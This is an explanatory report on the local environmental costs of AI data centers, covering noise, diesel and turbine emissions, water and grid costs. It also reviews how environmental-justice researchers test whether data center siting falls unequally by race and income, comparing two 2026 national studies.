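# Who bears the local environmental costs of AI data centers and their power supply

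## What does an AI data center put on the places around it?

A data center is one or more buildings full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. In an AI data center, the computers mainly train artificial intelligence models or run them for users. Both kinds need electricity around the clock, a way to remove the computers' heat, and backup power. Most of the environmental burden comes from the machinery that meets these needs, both on the site and far from it, including fans, diesel engines, transformers, gas turbines, and power plants. Some of that burden reaches only the people next door, but some reaches people in another state.

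A hyperscale data center is a very large facility that serves one big technology company. A colocation data center rents space to many customers, and is usually smaller and in or near a city. A campus is one or more data center buildings on a single site, which most datasets count as one facility. Bray and Dominici (2026), in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, put the usual minimum size of a hyperscale data center at tens of megawatts, and the size of the newest AI campuses at hundreds of megawatts to more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts).

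### The scale of the buildout

A megawatt (MW) measures the power a site draws at a given moment. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy a site uses when it draws one megawatt for one hour. Utilities size their lines and plants for the highest draw, in megawatts, while the pollution from those plants over a year depends on the megawatt-hours.

US data centers used an estimated 192 million MWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the June 2026 update from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The report's central projection for 2030 is 649 million MWh, or 11.8%, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, uses construction projects instead of chip shipments and gets a similar range of 9% to 17%. Much of the spread in the Berkeley figures comes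 from assumptions about how hard AI servers work when they answer users' requests and how much power they draw while they wait, which few outsiders can check. Higher values for those two assumptions alone raise the 2030 estimate by a fifth.

Individual sites are growing too. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, found an average capacity of 21 MW among data centers that opened between 2010 and 2023, and about 100 MW among those that opened or are scheduled to open between 2024 and 2030. These averages are rough because the researchers had capacity figures for only about half of the 5,105 campuses and filled in the rest from averages for the same state and year. The later group also consists largely of announced projects, and many of these will probably open late or never. If developers built everything they have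 announced, data centers would use about 2,086 million MWh in 2030, more than three times the Berkeley projection.

Most of the available data do not separate AI from other computing. Hernandez-Cortes and her coauthors count data centers of every kind, and Smith and colleagues leave out only cryptocurrency mining. In 2024, only 4.2 million of the 30.9 million servers running in US data centers had the specialized chips that most AI work requires, although each of those servers draws far more power than an ordinary one. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of all data center electricity by 2030. Research on where data centers stood up to 2023 therefore largely describes an older and smaller type of facility. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, does list AI data centers separately. In mid-2026 its list covered 99 of them, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing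 equipment.

### One campus, part by part

Land clearing for one campus in Epoch AI's records began in November 2021, and the first building started up in April 2024. Each building holds about 79 MW of computing equipment, and the whole project totals 395 MW, or five such buildings, at a projected cost of $15 billion. Cooling and other overhead typically add 20% to 50%, which brings the total to between 475 and 590 MW. If the finished campus draws 500 MW at its peak and two-thirds of that on average, it will use about 2.9 million MWh a year, about a third of the roughly 9 million MWh that the city of Seattle uses.

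Servers sit in cabinets called racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws 10 kilowatts, while a current AI rack, a little over two meters tall, draws more than 100, about as much as 100 American homes. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which air cannot carry away fast enough. Operators therefore run liquid through metal plates on the chips, and the liquid passes the heat to a loop of water that carries it to equipment outdoors.

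Cooling equipment comes in two common forms. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating some of its water, so it needs a steady supply of new water. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over refrigerated coils. This saves water but tends to use more electricity, which moves part of the burden from the water supply to the power plant. Both depend on large fans. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies seven cooling towers from the air, each with two fans 5.5 meters across.

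Neighbors hear a data center at all times of day mainly because of its cooling fans. An AI facility runs near its peak for long stretches, so the cooling rarely slows. Transformers add a low hum. Bray and Dominici collected reported sound levels from 39 to above 70 decibels, weighted to human hearing, but the readings were taken at different distances and with different instruments, many of them residents' own meters. They found no peer-reviewed measurements at any named hyperscale site in the United States.

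How far the sound carries depends on the terrain. Sound that spreads freely loses 20 decibels with every tenfold increase in distance. In *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center*, Buxton (2026) simulated a low, 100-hertz hum from a site under construction beside the Ohio River in Beaver County, Pennsylvania. Buxton assumed a level of 100 decibels at 10 meters, which free spreading alone would reduce to 60 at one kilometer. In the simulation, the slopes facing the site on both sides of the river received more than that, and the land behind the ridges received much less. Because the starting level is assumed, the simulation is better evidence of which places would get more noise than of how loud it would be.

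Local rules and studies suggest the distances at which officials and developers worry about data center noise. Linn Valley, Kansas, has drafted an ordinance that would keep data centers at least 500 feet (about 150 meters) from homes, and large ones at least 1,000 feet. Justified DataPower's *Raylan Data Center Noise Summary Report* (2026) models sound at homes 3,200 to 5,700 feet (roughly 1 to 1.7 kilometers) from a campus near Hawesville, Kentucky.

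Rows of backup generators, usually diesel, stand beside the buildings and take over when the main power supply fails. The plans for one data center in Project Rainier, a joint effort by Amazon and the AI company Anthropic, include 238 of them. The generators seldom run. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Health-Informed Computing* that those at Virginia data centers often run for maintenance 10 to 20 hours a year. But they pollute heavily when they run. According to emission factors that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026) compiled in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* for equipment without exhaust controls, a diesel generator emits about 45 times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as a gas-fired plant and more than three times as much as a coal plant.

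Nitrogen oxides (NOx) are gases that form when fuel burns. One of them, nitrogen dioxide (NO2), irritates the airways and is linked to asthma. *Community Health Impacts From Natural Gas Pipeline Compressor Stations* (Davis, Frazier and colleagues, 2023) explains that NOx also reacts in sunlight, usually within hours, to make ozone, the main harmful ingredient of smog. Fine particulate matter (PM2.5) consists of particles no more than 2.5 thousandths of a millimeter across, small enough to get past the airways' defenses and into the lung tissue. Some of it comes directly from exhaust pipes and smokestacks, and the rest forms in the air downwind, partly from NOx. US regulators treat PM2.5 as harmful even at concentrations below the legal standard.

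A large site can wait years for a connection to the grid, and some developers put gas turbines on or near the site to start sooner. The developers of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, planned to begin this way and add grid power later. Turbines that supply the main load can run day and night, so they can affect neighbors for many more hours than a diesel engine that starts up for tests.

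Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellite readings to measure how far NO2 spreads from the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power the Colossus 2 data center. The increase in NO2 fell by half about 3.9 kilometers from the turbines. The exhaust also forms particles, which do harm much farther away. In the researchers' air quality model, only half of the early deaths from those particles occur within about 150 kilometers of the site.

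When a data center draws power from the grid, much of its pollution comes from power plants elsewhere. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid use the term "marginal generators" for the plants that produce more electricity to meet the added demand. In the United States, these are often gas plants and sometimes coal plants. They may be in another county or state, and Han and colleagues note that their pollution can travel hundreds of miles farther.

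Connecting a data center to the grid requires a substation, where transformers step the voltage down, and often new transmission lines. The utility has to provide for the most power the campus might draw, though Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers currently use only about half of the connection capacity they request. Unless regulators assign these costs to the data center, the utility recovers them from customers throughout its territory. JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, concluded that data centers there were paying their full cost of service, but that growing demand would likely raise other customers' costs. In June 2026, federal energy regulators opened an inquiry into whether regional grids divide the cost of upgrades fairly (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*).

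Data centers draw water from a particular river basin, aquifer or town system, so the national total is a poor measure of their effect on any one supply. Where large facilities cluster, their combined demand can match that of small towns, according to the University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*. Nationally, data centers directly used about 17.4 billion gallons in 2023, a small amount compared with American agriculture, which used some 2,000 times as much.

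### Who counts as local

The table sets out these burdens with the rough distance that each one covers.

| Source | Burden | Rough reach | Who lives with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling fans, transformers, engines | Noise, often a low hum | Hundreds of meters, more on exposed slopes | The nearest households |
| Diesel generators and on-site gas turbines | NO2 | A few kilometers | Surrounding neighborhoods |
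| On-site engines and distant power plants | PM2.5 and ozone | Hundreds of kilometers | People downwind, often in other states |
| Evaporative cooling | Demand for water | A river basin or aquifer | Everyone on the same supply |
| Grid connection, new lines and plants | Higher electricity bills | A utility's territory | The utility's other customers |

The evidence behind the rows is uneven. Satellites have measured how far NO2 spreads from a data center's own turbines, but only at one site. Estimates of how far PM2.5 spreads come from models that researchers have long used for power plants. The evidence on noise consists of scattered readings, a few simulations and the distances that local governments write into their rules.

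Counting the people who live near data centers can mislead for the same reason. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* reports that 38% of Americans live within five miles (eight kilometers) of an operating data center. Few people five miles away would hear a fan, and at Southaven the added NO2 drops by half well within that distance, but fine particles affect people far beyond it. Many siting studies use the census tract, an area of about 4,000 people. Tracts may work for studying noise in a city, where they are compact, but they cannot show who breathes the smoke from a power plant two counties away or who pays for a transmission line.

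Fairness also depends on who has a say in decisions. US regulators have defined environmental justice as the fair treatment and meaningful involvement of all people, whatever their race or income, and Davis and colleagues follow that definition. Fair treatment, which scholars call the distributive part, means that no group should bear a disproportionate share of the pollution or other damage. Meaningful involvement, the procedural part, means that people can take part in decisions that affect their lives and that their views can influence the result.

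A rich suburb may get a noisy campus after a hearing that gave its residents no real influence, while a poor town may bargain hard and accept one on good terms. The people harmed by a data center and the people who have a say in it also often live in different jurisdictions. The noise study for the Kentucky campus includes homes across the river in Indiana. Mississippi authorized the Southaven turbines, but about two-thirds of the people in the area where Qiang and colleagues found the clearest rise in NO2 live in Tennessee.

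## How do researchers test whether siting is unequal?

Since the early 1980s, researchers have studied who lives beside unwanted facilities, most often sites that handle hazardous waste. Their methods carry over to data centers, and so do the disputes about them. Two careful teams can study the same kind of facility and reach opposite answers, because the result depends on five choices:

1. Which facilities to count. A list may include one type or several, and it may or may not include sites that have closed or that exist only as announcements.
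2. Which area to treat as a facility's neighborhood. It may be the census tract or zip code where the facility stands, or a circle around it.
3. Which places to compare those neighborhoods with, such as the rest of the country or the rest of the same city.
4. Which other differences between places to adjust for, such as income or population density. Researchers call these controls.
5. How to express the gap. It may be a difference in percentage points or a ratio.

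### The first studies and the 1994 challenge

In 1982, North Carolina opened a landfill for soil contaminated with toxic chemicals (PCBs) in Warren County, where most residents were Black. Protests followed, and police made more than 500 arrests. Two members of Congress then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, to find out who lived around such landfills in the Southeast.

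GAO's *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills* (1983) covers the four landfills in eight states that took hazardous waste from elsewhere. The host areas were 90%, 66%, 52% and 38% Black, compared with 22% to 30% for the three states they were in. GAO did not examine why the sites were chosen, who lived there at the time, or how the host areas compared with others in the same state. Four landfills are also too few to establish a pattern.

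The choice of area changes which of GAO's four landfills count as being in a majority-Black area. The landfill in Sumter County, South Carolina, was in a census area that was 38% Black, but the three other census areas within about four miles were 69% to 92% Black, and the four together were 65% Black. Around the landfill in Chester County, South Carolina, adding the nearby areas lowers the Black share from 52% to 41%. The total is three of the four landfills with or without the nearby areas.

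The United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice, which had joined the Warren County protests, published the first national study, *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*, in 1987. It compared zip codes with and without commercial hazardous waste facilities, which accept other companies' waste for a fee. Minority residents averaged 12% of the population in zip codes without a facility, 24% in those with one, and 38% in those with two or more or with one of the country's five largest landfills. Race predicted the location of facilities better than income or home values did, even after adjustments for region and urbanization.

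The Commission also counted people who lived in communities with closed or abandoned toxic waste sites. Three of every five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in such communities, but so did more than half of all Americans, so the gap was far smaller than it would seem from the first figure alone.

In 1994, Douglas Anderton and other researchers at the University of Massachusetts challenged the Commission's main result. In *Hazardous Waste Facilities*, they repeated the national test with census tracts, which are generally smaller than zip codes. In a companion paper, they found that host tracts had a slightly smaller share of Black residents than other tracts. They also changed the comparison group to include only tracts in metropolitan areas that already had a facility. This excludes places where waste companies may never have considered building, but it also means the test can't detect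 inequality between metropolitan areas.

### Host tracts and circles

The host-tract method compares the people in census tracts that contain a facility with the people in all other tracts. It assumes that residents of the host tract live closer to the facility than everyone else. Mohai and Saha (2007), in *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste*, argued that comparing tracts this way hid much of the racial disparity.

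One test compares residents of census tracts that host a facility with residents of other tracts, but the host tract's residents are often not the people who live closest to the facility. Mohai and Saha found that 49% of U.S. commercial hazardous waste facilities stood within a quarter of a mile (400 meters) of their tract's boundary, and 71% within half a mile. People just across the boundary count as part of the comparison group, although they may live closer to the facility than most of the host tract's residents do. Host tracts also ranged from less than a tenth of a square mile to more than 7,500 square miles. In the largest ones, many residents who count as neighbors of the facility may live an hour's drive from it.

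Distance-based methods start from the facility's exact position and draw a circle around it, often with a radius of one to three miles. Since the census does not publish figures for circles, researchers estimate them from the figures for tracts or other census areas. One rule, 50% areal containment, counts a whole tract if at least half of its area lies inside the circle and otherwise leaves it out. The other, areal apportionment, counts the same share of a tract's population as the share of its area inside the circle, so a tract with a quarter of its area inside contributes a quarter of its population. This assumes that people live evenly spread across the tract.

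Mohai and Saha applied these methods and the host-tract method to the same 608 facilities and the same 1990 census. People of color made up 25.4% of the population in host tracts and 24.2% elsewhere. With 50% areal containment and a one-mile radius, they made up 46.2% of the people near facilities and 24.0% of those farther away. With areal apportionment, their share near facilities was 43.2%. The gap in poverty rates also grew, from half a percentage point with the host-tract method to 7.6 points with 50% areal containment. Building the circles from smaller census areas or from zip codes made little difference.

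Some of that jump probably comes from a shift in weight toward cities. Host tracts have roughly similar populations, so a rural facility counts about as much as an urban one. Within a one-mile circle, an urban facility may have thousands of neighbors and a rural one a few dozen, so urban neighborhoods dominate the total. The containment rule adds to this shift. A one-mile circle covers 3.1 square miles, so it cannot contain half the area of any tract larger than 6.3 square miles. A facility in the middle of a large rural tract can therefore be counted as having no neighbors. This matters for data centers because Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found that developers plan many of them in thinly populated tracts.

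Cities do not explain the whole difference, however. Mohai and Saha compared the circles around the 608 facilities with circles around 608 random points, split between metropolitan and other areas in the same proportions. After controlling for income, employment, education and occupation, they found that race still predicted where facilities were located. With host tracts and the same controls, race did not predict location, and occupation was the strongest predictor. A researcher using host tracts might conclude that blue-collar neighborhoods simply lacked political influence, while one using circles would conclude that race mattered as well.

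Chakraborty, Maantay and Brender (2011), who reviewed the methods of 80 quantitative studies, also favored distance-based methods. Another solution is to use home addresses instead of census areas. *Racial and Socioeconomic Disparities in Residential Proximity to Polluting Industrial Facilities* measures the distance from the home of each person in a national survey to the nearest plants. A survey covers far fewer people than a census, but researchers don't have to guess where in a tract each person lives.

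### Odds ratios and controls

Many siting studies report their results as odds ratios. In a hypothetical country, 40 of 1,000 majority-Black tracts host a facility, as do 80 of 4,000 majority-white tracts. The odds of hosting are the number of tracts that host a facility divided by the number that don't. That is 40 divided by 960, or 0.0417, for majority-Black tracts, and 80 divided by 3,920, or 0.0204, for majority-white tracts. Dividing the first result by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.04. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. When hosting is rare, as it is here, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the hosting rates, which are 4% and 2%.

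With 120 facilities in all, chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 3.0. But majority-Black tracts may differ from majority-white ones in other ways. The table divides the same tracts into urban and non-urban.

| Tracts | Majority-Black tracts with a facility | Majority-white tracts with a facility | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 of 1,000 | 80 of 4,000 | 2.04 |
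| Urban | 38 of 800 | 47 of 1,000 | 1.01 |
| Other | 2 of 200 | 33 of 3,000 | 0.91 |

The gap nearly disappears. Almost 5% of urban tracts host a facility whatever their racial makeup, compared with about 1% of other tracts. The overall ratio is 2.04 because 80% of the majority-Black tracts are urban, compared with only 25% of the majority-white ones. The last row is weak evidence by itself because it depends on only two facilities in majority-Black tracts, and one more would raise its ratio from 0.91 to 1.37.

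Researchers usually adjust for several characteristics at once with logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of having a facility nearby change with each characteristic while the others stay fixed. Mohai and Saha (2015), in *Which came first, people or pollution?*, used it to study tracts near hazardous waste facilities that opened between 1976 and 1980. With only race and ethnicity in the model, a Hispanic share ten percentage points higher went with about 24% higher odds of having a facility nearby (a regression coefficient, or log odds ratio, of 2.114). After controls for property values, education and occupation, the figure was about 20% (a coefficient of 1.846), so the controls accounted for only a small part of the disparity.

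Whether researchers should control for a factor depends on why it is correlated with race. Suppose companies in the invented country build in cities to be near their customers, and would do so regardless of who lived there. City location then explains the racial gap, and omitting it would make race look like a cause when it is not. But majority-Black tracts still host facilities at twice the rate, and their residents still hear the noise, whether or not researchers include the control.

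If "urban" in the table were replaced with "near a high-voltage power line" and every number stayed the same, adjusting for power lines would also make the gap vanish. But if planners had routed those lines through Black neighborhoods decades earlier because they expected less resistance there, race would have determined where the lines went, and the lines would have determined where the facilities went. Adjusting for the lines would then remove part of the disparity that the study was meant to measure. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, no calculation can tell them apart, and a researcher has to find out how the lines came to be there.

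*The Search for Environmental Justice* (Allen, Fanucchi and colleagues, 2019) describes how Birmingham, Alabama, kept its racial zoning after the Supreme Court ruled against such ordinances in 1917. Racial zoning maps guided the city's commercial and residential planning for decades afterward. A company that builds only on industrial land in such a city today may follow those old maps without any interest in race. Mohai and Saha (2015), in a companion review also titled *Which came first, people or pollution?*, call it "side-effect discrimination" when discrimination in one policy area produces unequal results in another, even without intent.

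Existing industry can also attract more industry. Davis and colleagues note that companies often place the compressor stations that keep gas moving through pipelines near other industrial sites, where zoning and access are convenient. A study of these stations that adjusted for industrial zoning would show whether companies treat similar industrial areas differently by race. Without that adjustment, it would answer the simpler question of who ends up living near the stations. Both results are useful, and a study that reports only the adjusted one leaves that question unanswered.

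Some controls can also mislead because the facility itself affects them. If a facility lowers the value of nearby homes, property values measured after it opened partly reflect that effect. Adjusting for them can make it look as though the facility was built there because land was already cheap.

### Which came first

A single census cannot show whether a company chose a poor neighborhood or the neighborhood became poor after the company arrived. Noise, odors and falling home prices may lead wealthier residents to leave, and cheaper housing may then attract people with less money. Economists call this "coming to the nuisance". The distinction affects the remedy, because stricter rules on where companies may build would help little if people moved in and out afterward for these reasons. Housing discrimination can also limit where families of color can move, even when they have the money.

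Early studies that followed neighborhoods over time disagreed. According to Mohai and Saha's review, two national studies in the 1990s compared host tracts across several censuses and found little support for either explanation. A 2001 study of the Los Angeles area instead used distances of a quarter mile and one mile from hazardous waste facilities. It found that the facilities went to neighborhoods where the minority share was already high, or where one ethnic group was replacing another. It found no evidence that minority residents moved toward the facilities later.

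Mohai and Saha then ran a national test with distance-based methods. They sorted 319 facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995 into five-year groups and drew a three-kilometer circle around each one. For each group, they used the census nearest to the opening dates to see who lived inside the circles at the time, and other censuses from 1970 to 2000 to follow the changes before and after the facilities opened.

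In every group, the white share of the population near the sites was already lower than in the rest of the country when the facilities opened. The gap usually widened in later years, largely because white residents moved out and Hispanic and Asian residents moved in. But where earlier census data were available, they showed that these changes had generally begun before the facility opened. Mohai and Saha concluded that companies tended to build in neighborhoods whose populations were already changing, perhaps because residents there were less able to organize against the facilities.

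The evidence for unequal siting is strong in the simple comparison but less consistent after controls. For facilities that opened from 1971 to 1975, neither the Black nor the Hispanic share of residents predicted more facilities once the researchers adjusted for property values, education and occupation. For 1991 to 1995, when only 24 facilities opened, the Asian share predicted more facilities, but the Black and Hispanic shares did not. The list includes only facilities still operating in 1999, so the results for the 1960s and 1970s could be inaccurate if facilities that closed earlier were in different kinds of neighborhoods.

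Later moves can still add to the disparity. The review describes a 2014 study that followed individual households from 1991 to 2007. White families who moved frequently tended to go to less polluted tracts with each move, while Black families who moved frequently tended to go to more polluted ones. Differences in income and other circumstances did not explain the gap. Most of the evidence on timing concerns hazardous waste. A recently opened data center has not been there long enough to change who lives nearby.

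### What to count and what to measure

Waste studies often count each facility once, but this works poorly for data centers because they vary so much in size. Suppose ten 20-megawatt data centers stand in majority-Black city tracts and two 500-megawatt campuses stand in majority-white rural ones. Majority-Black tracts then host 83% of the facilities but only 17% of the capacity. The facility count shows how many neighborhoods host a data center. Capacity more closely reflects demand for electricity and cooling, but it does not show how many people live near each site or how much pollution reaches them.

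Researchers need data on exposure, the amount of a pollutant that reaches people. Distance from the source is a convenient but sometimes poor substitute. *Validating and Refining EPA's Traffic Exposure Screening Measure* (Rowangould, Rowangould and colleagues, 2018) tested an index that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to flag neighborhoods with heavy traffic pollution. The index combines the amount of traffic on nearby roads with the distance of those roads from people's homes. The study compared the index with a detailed model of how fine particles from vehicles spread in seven areas around the Houston Ship Channel, an industrial waterway in Texas.

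Correlations between the index and modeled traffic pollution ranged from 0.04 to 0.65 across the seven areas, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. In the area with the lowest correlation, the index was almost useless for identifying the blocks with the dirtiest air from traffic. Much of the error came from averaging the index over groups of blocks, and calculating it for single blocks made the match much better. Adding wind direction brought no clear further improvement. The comparison covers only particles that come directly from vehicles, and it assumes the model's results are correct.

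Modeling exposure from a facility requires data on its emissions, stack height and the local weather. Companies and regulators often lack complete records, which is why Mohai and Saha defend using distance alone in national studies. Distance also works well for burdens that weaken quickly farther from the site, such as noise, or that have no emissions to model, such as an ugly view. It works less well for exhaust. At Southaven, a study of only the host tract would miss most of the people under the turbines' plume.

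### Unequal outcomes and intent

These methods all measure outcomes, so they can't show what the people who chose a site intended. For example, GAO reports that before North Carolina chose Warren County for a landfill, it evaluated more than 90 locations against criteria such as soil, size and distance from population centers. The state considered the last two sites, in Warren and Chatham counties, essentially equal, but the Chatham site was publicly owned and the county refused to sell it.

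In July 1982, the local chapter of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, asked a federal court to stop the Warren County landfill as racially discriminatory. The court refused, noting that nobody had suggested in the earlier hearings and lawsuits that race was a motive, and that the state had chosen the site mainly because it was available. The landfill was still built in a township that was 66% Black, in a state that was 22% Black. The United Church of Christ's definition of racism includes unintentional uses of power, so the Commission could call that outcome racist without disputing the court's account of the motive.

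If race still predicts where facilities are built after researchers control for income and land values, cheap land is a less likely explanation. The remaining racial disparity may come from deliberate targeting, old zoning, or something the researchers did not measure, such as highway access. Only records of the decision, such as letters, meeting minutes and lists of rejected sites, can show which.

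### The older pattern

By the 2020s, the evidence of unequal outcomes covered much more than hazardous waste. *Recent Findings and Methodologies in Economics Research in Environmental Justice* (Cain, Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a decade of work from economics, sociology, public health and other fields. Two of its coauthors, Danae Hernandez-Cortes and Paige Weber, later coauthored the national study of data center locations. That study cites the review for earlier research establishing that many kinds of unwanted facilities are more likely to be in places with lower incomes and larger nonwhite populations. Researchers now compare data centers against this pattern.

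The pattern has exceptions. GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995) found that minority and low-income residents were not overrepresented near ordinary municipal landfills. GAO also warned that earlier studies were hard to generalize from because they covered different kinds of facilities and defined minority groups differently.

Researchers agree less about the causes. Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins (2019), in *Environmental Justice*, consider four: companies may choose disadvantaged neighborhoods, poorer households may move toward pollution, markets may bring polluters and poorer households together, and governments may discriminate in politics or enforcement. They concluded that the evidence did not yet show how much each one matters.

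## Who lives where data centers are built?

Two national studies from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions. In May, Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues reported that US data centers are not systematically built in places with lower incomes, more poverty or smaller white populations. In November, the Multiracial Democracy Project's *Redlining in the Age of AI*, by researchers from George Washington University and American University, reported that the odds of hosting a data center were 2.2 times as high for a majority-Black neighborhood as for a white neighborhood in the same state.

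The studies conflict much less than their headlines do. Most of the campuses in the May study do not exist yet, and most of those that do are in neighborhoods that are less white than average, which is consistent with the November study. It is still unclear how much of the racial gap comes from building in metropolitan areas, and whether the largest sites follow the same pattern as the rest.

### The two national studies

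For the May study, Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues used a commercial list of data center campuses that the company Aterio compiled from announcements, permits, utility filings and satellite images. They matched each campus to its census tract and grouped the host tracts by the year in which a campus opened or is due to open. They compared the average host tract with the average of all other tracts, using 2020 census figures throughout and without controlling for other differences between tracts.

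| Average across tracts | Hosts of campuses opened 2010–2023 | Hosts of campuses opened 2024–2025 | Hosts of campuses planned for 2026–2030 | Other tracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of host tracts | 728 | 142 | 705 | – |
| Non-Hispanic white share | 50% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Median income | $95,200 | $112,900 | $91,600 | $85,700 |
| Share in poverty | 14% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| People per square kilometer | 1,534 | 610 | 383 | about 2,080 |
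| Rural share of residents | 8% | 22% | 41% | 22–23% |

Tracts where campuses opened between 2010 and 2023 were eight percentage points less white than other tracts. With 728 host tracts, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Tracts where campuses opened in 2024 and 2025 were three points less white, but there are only 142 of them, so that gap could easily be due to chance. Tracts with planned campuses are about two points whiter than the rest, a small difference but probably not due to chance. When campuses are grouped by opening year, host tracts are on average less white than other tracts through 2027, and clearly whiter only for campuses due between 2028 and 2030.

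The study's summary on race therefore fits 2010 to 2030 as a whole, but not most of the campuses already running. Its summary on income is more consistent, since median incomes in host tracts were higher than elsewhere in all three periods, by 11% in the first, 32% in the second and 7% in the third.

The November study covers 5,291 data centers and about 81,000 census tracts. *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center* (Gault, 2026) reports its main results. Compared with white neighborhoods in the same state, the odds of hosting a data center were 2.2 times as high in majority-Black neighborhoods, 2.6 times as high in majority-Hispanic ones and 4.2 times as high in majority-Asian ones. The odds also rose with each group's share of residents. The researchers say the disparities persisted after they adjusted for income, education, population, land cost, distance to major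 transmission lines, and state.

### Existing sites and announced sites

The 5,105 campuses and 5,291 data centers are almost certainly not the same set of facilities, even though the totals are similar. On the May list, an average of 65 campuses a month are due to open from 2026 through 2030. That is 3,900 campuses, or about three-quarters of the list, so only about 1,200 had opened by the end of 2025.

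Other counts of data centers are much higher. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* describes a study of 4,283 data centers. Hampton and Nost (2025), in *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution*, put their 550 sites at just under 10% of all US data centers, which implies a total of more than 5,500. The May list has fewer existing sites partly because it counts a whole campus once and leaves out campuses with no known opening date. It is unclear whether the November list includes planned sites, but its length suggests that most of its data centers were already built. If so, its results are best compared with the first column of the table, where the host tracts are less white.

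An eight-point gap between averages may sound too small to go with an odds ratio of 2.2, but the two are similar in size. Tracts differ widely in their racial makeup. Among tracts without a data center, the white share has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Suppose the logarithm of the odds of hosting rises in a straight line with the share of residents who are people of color, meaning everyone except non-Hispanic white residents. The slope of that line is then roughly the gap between the averages divided by the square of the standard deviation:

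0.08 ÷ 0.29² ≈ 0.95

The log odds would rise by 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57, between a tract where 20% of residents are people of color and one where 80% are, for an odds ratio of about 1.8. The same calculation for planned campuses gives an odds ratio of about 0.9, meaning slightly lower odds in the 80% tract. The conversion is rough because it groups all people of color together and compares tracts nationally rather than within states, but it removes most of the apparent contradiction about existing sites.

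Neither study implies that a typical Black or Hispanic neighborhood has a data center. Between 2010 and 2023, campuses opened in 728 tracts, less than 1% of all US tracts. Even if a tract's chance of getting a data center doubles, it remains low, although the difference matters a good deal to the people who live in the tracts where campuses opened.

Many host neighborhoods are probably racially mixed. The white share varies less among the 2010–2023 host tracts than among other tracts, with a standard deviation of 24 points compared with 29, which suggests that relatively few host tracts are almost entirely white or almost entirely nonwhite. A suburb that is 40% white, 25% Asian, 20% Hispanic and 15% Black would lower the average white share of host tracts and so affect the May study's result, but it would not count as a majority-Black, majority-Hispanic or majority-Asian neighborhood in the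 odds ratios.

### City, suburb and countryside

Some of the racial gap could still come from geography, because companies have built most data centers in and around cities, where more people of color live. The November study reports that its results hold despite this, but the controls it lists do not include population density. The list may be incomplete, since it begins with "factors such as."

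Population is a poor substitute for population density, because census tracts contain similar numbers of people in cities and in the countryside. The cost of land is a better substitute, because land usually costs most where people live closest together. Comparing tracts within the same state removes differences between states such as Virginia and Wyoming, but not differences between Richmond and the Virginia countryside.

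Controlling for density would not necessarily shrink the gap. In the May study, the 2010–2023 host tracts were less densely populated than other tracts on average, yet only 8% of their residents were rural, compared with 23% elsewhere. This is possible because companies built few data centers in open country and few in the most crowded city neighborhoods, which raise the national average density. Many are instead in suburbs and on the industrial edges of cities.

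If researchers controlled for density as a single number, the racial gap might grow, because majority-Black tracts tend to be denser than majority-white ones and denser tracts have hosted fewer data centers. If they instead separated rural tracts from all others, the gap would probably shrink, because rural tracts are mostly white and until recently hosted few data centers. A more convincing test would compare tracts of similar density within the same metropolitan area.

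NYU Tandon reports that 97.5% of the 4,283 data centers are inside metropolitan or micropolitan areas, which are built around a city or a smaller town. The rest are on average 8.5 miles (14 kilometers) from the nearest urban edge. Metropolitan and micropolitan areas consist of whole counties, often with a lot of farmland, and more than nine in ten Americans live in one. A campus in a former cornfield an hour from Washington can count as metropolitan, so the university's announcement goes too far in concluding that the cloud "lives downtown". The finding is compatible with the low densities in the May study and with planned campuses going to tracts where 41% of the residents are rural.

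### Less white, but not poorer

Neighborhoods near hazardous waste sites tend to be both less white and poorer than others. Census tracts with existing data centers also have smaller white populations than other tracts, but they have higher incomes and, for 2010–2023, the same poverty rate.

Comparing tracts with equal incomes would probably widen the racial gap, because neighborhoods with data centers tend to have higher incomes, while neighborhoods with more people of color tend to have lower ones. For waste facilities, adjusting for economic differences usually narrows the gap. The disparity in the November study remained after controlling for income, but this is less surprising than it would be for a landfill, and it provides little evidence about whether something else, such as density, explains the gap.

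The odds ratio of 4.2 for majority-Asian neighborhoods also fits poorly with the idea that data centers are built in poor areas. Asian households have a higher median income than white households nationally, and many majority-Asian neighborhoods are in prosperous suburbs of a few large metropolitan areas. Because majority-Asian tracts are uncommon, a few clusters of data centers could account for much of the ratio.

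However, averages can hide poor host neighborhoods. Income and poverty vary more among the 2010–2023 host tracts than among other tracts. The group seems to include both wealthy suburbs and places much poorer than the average.

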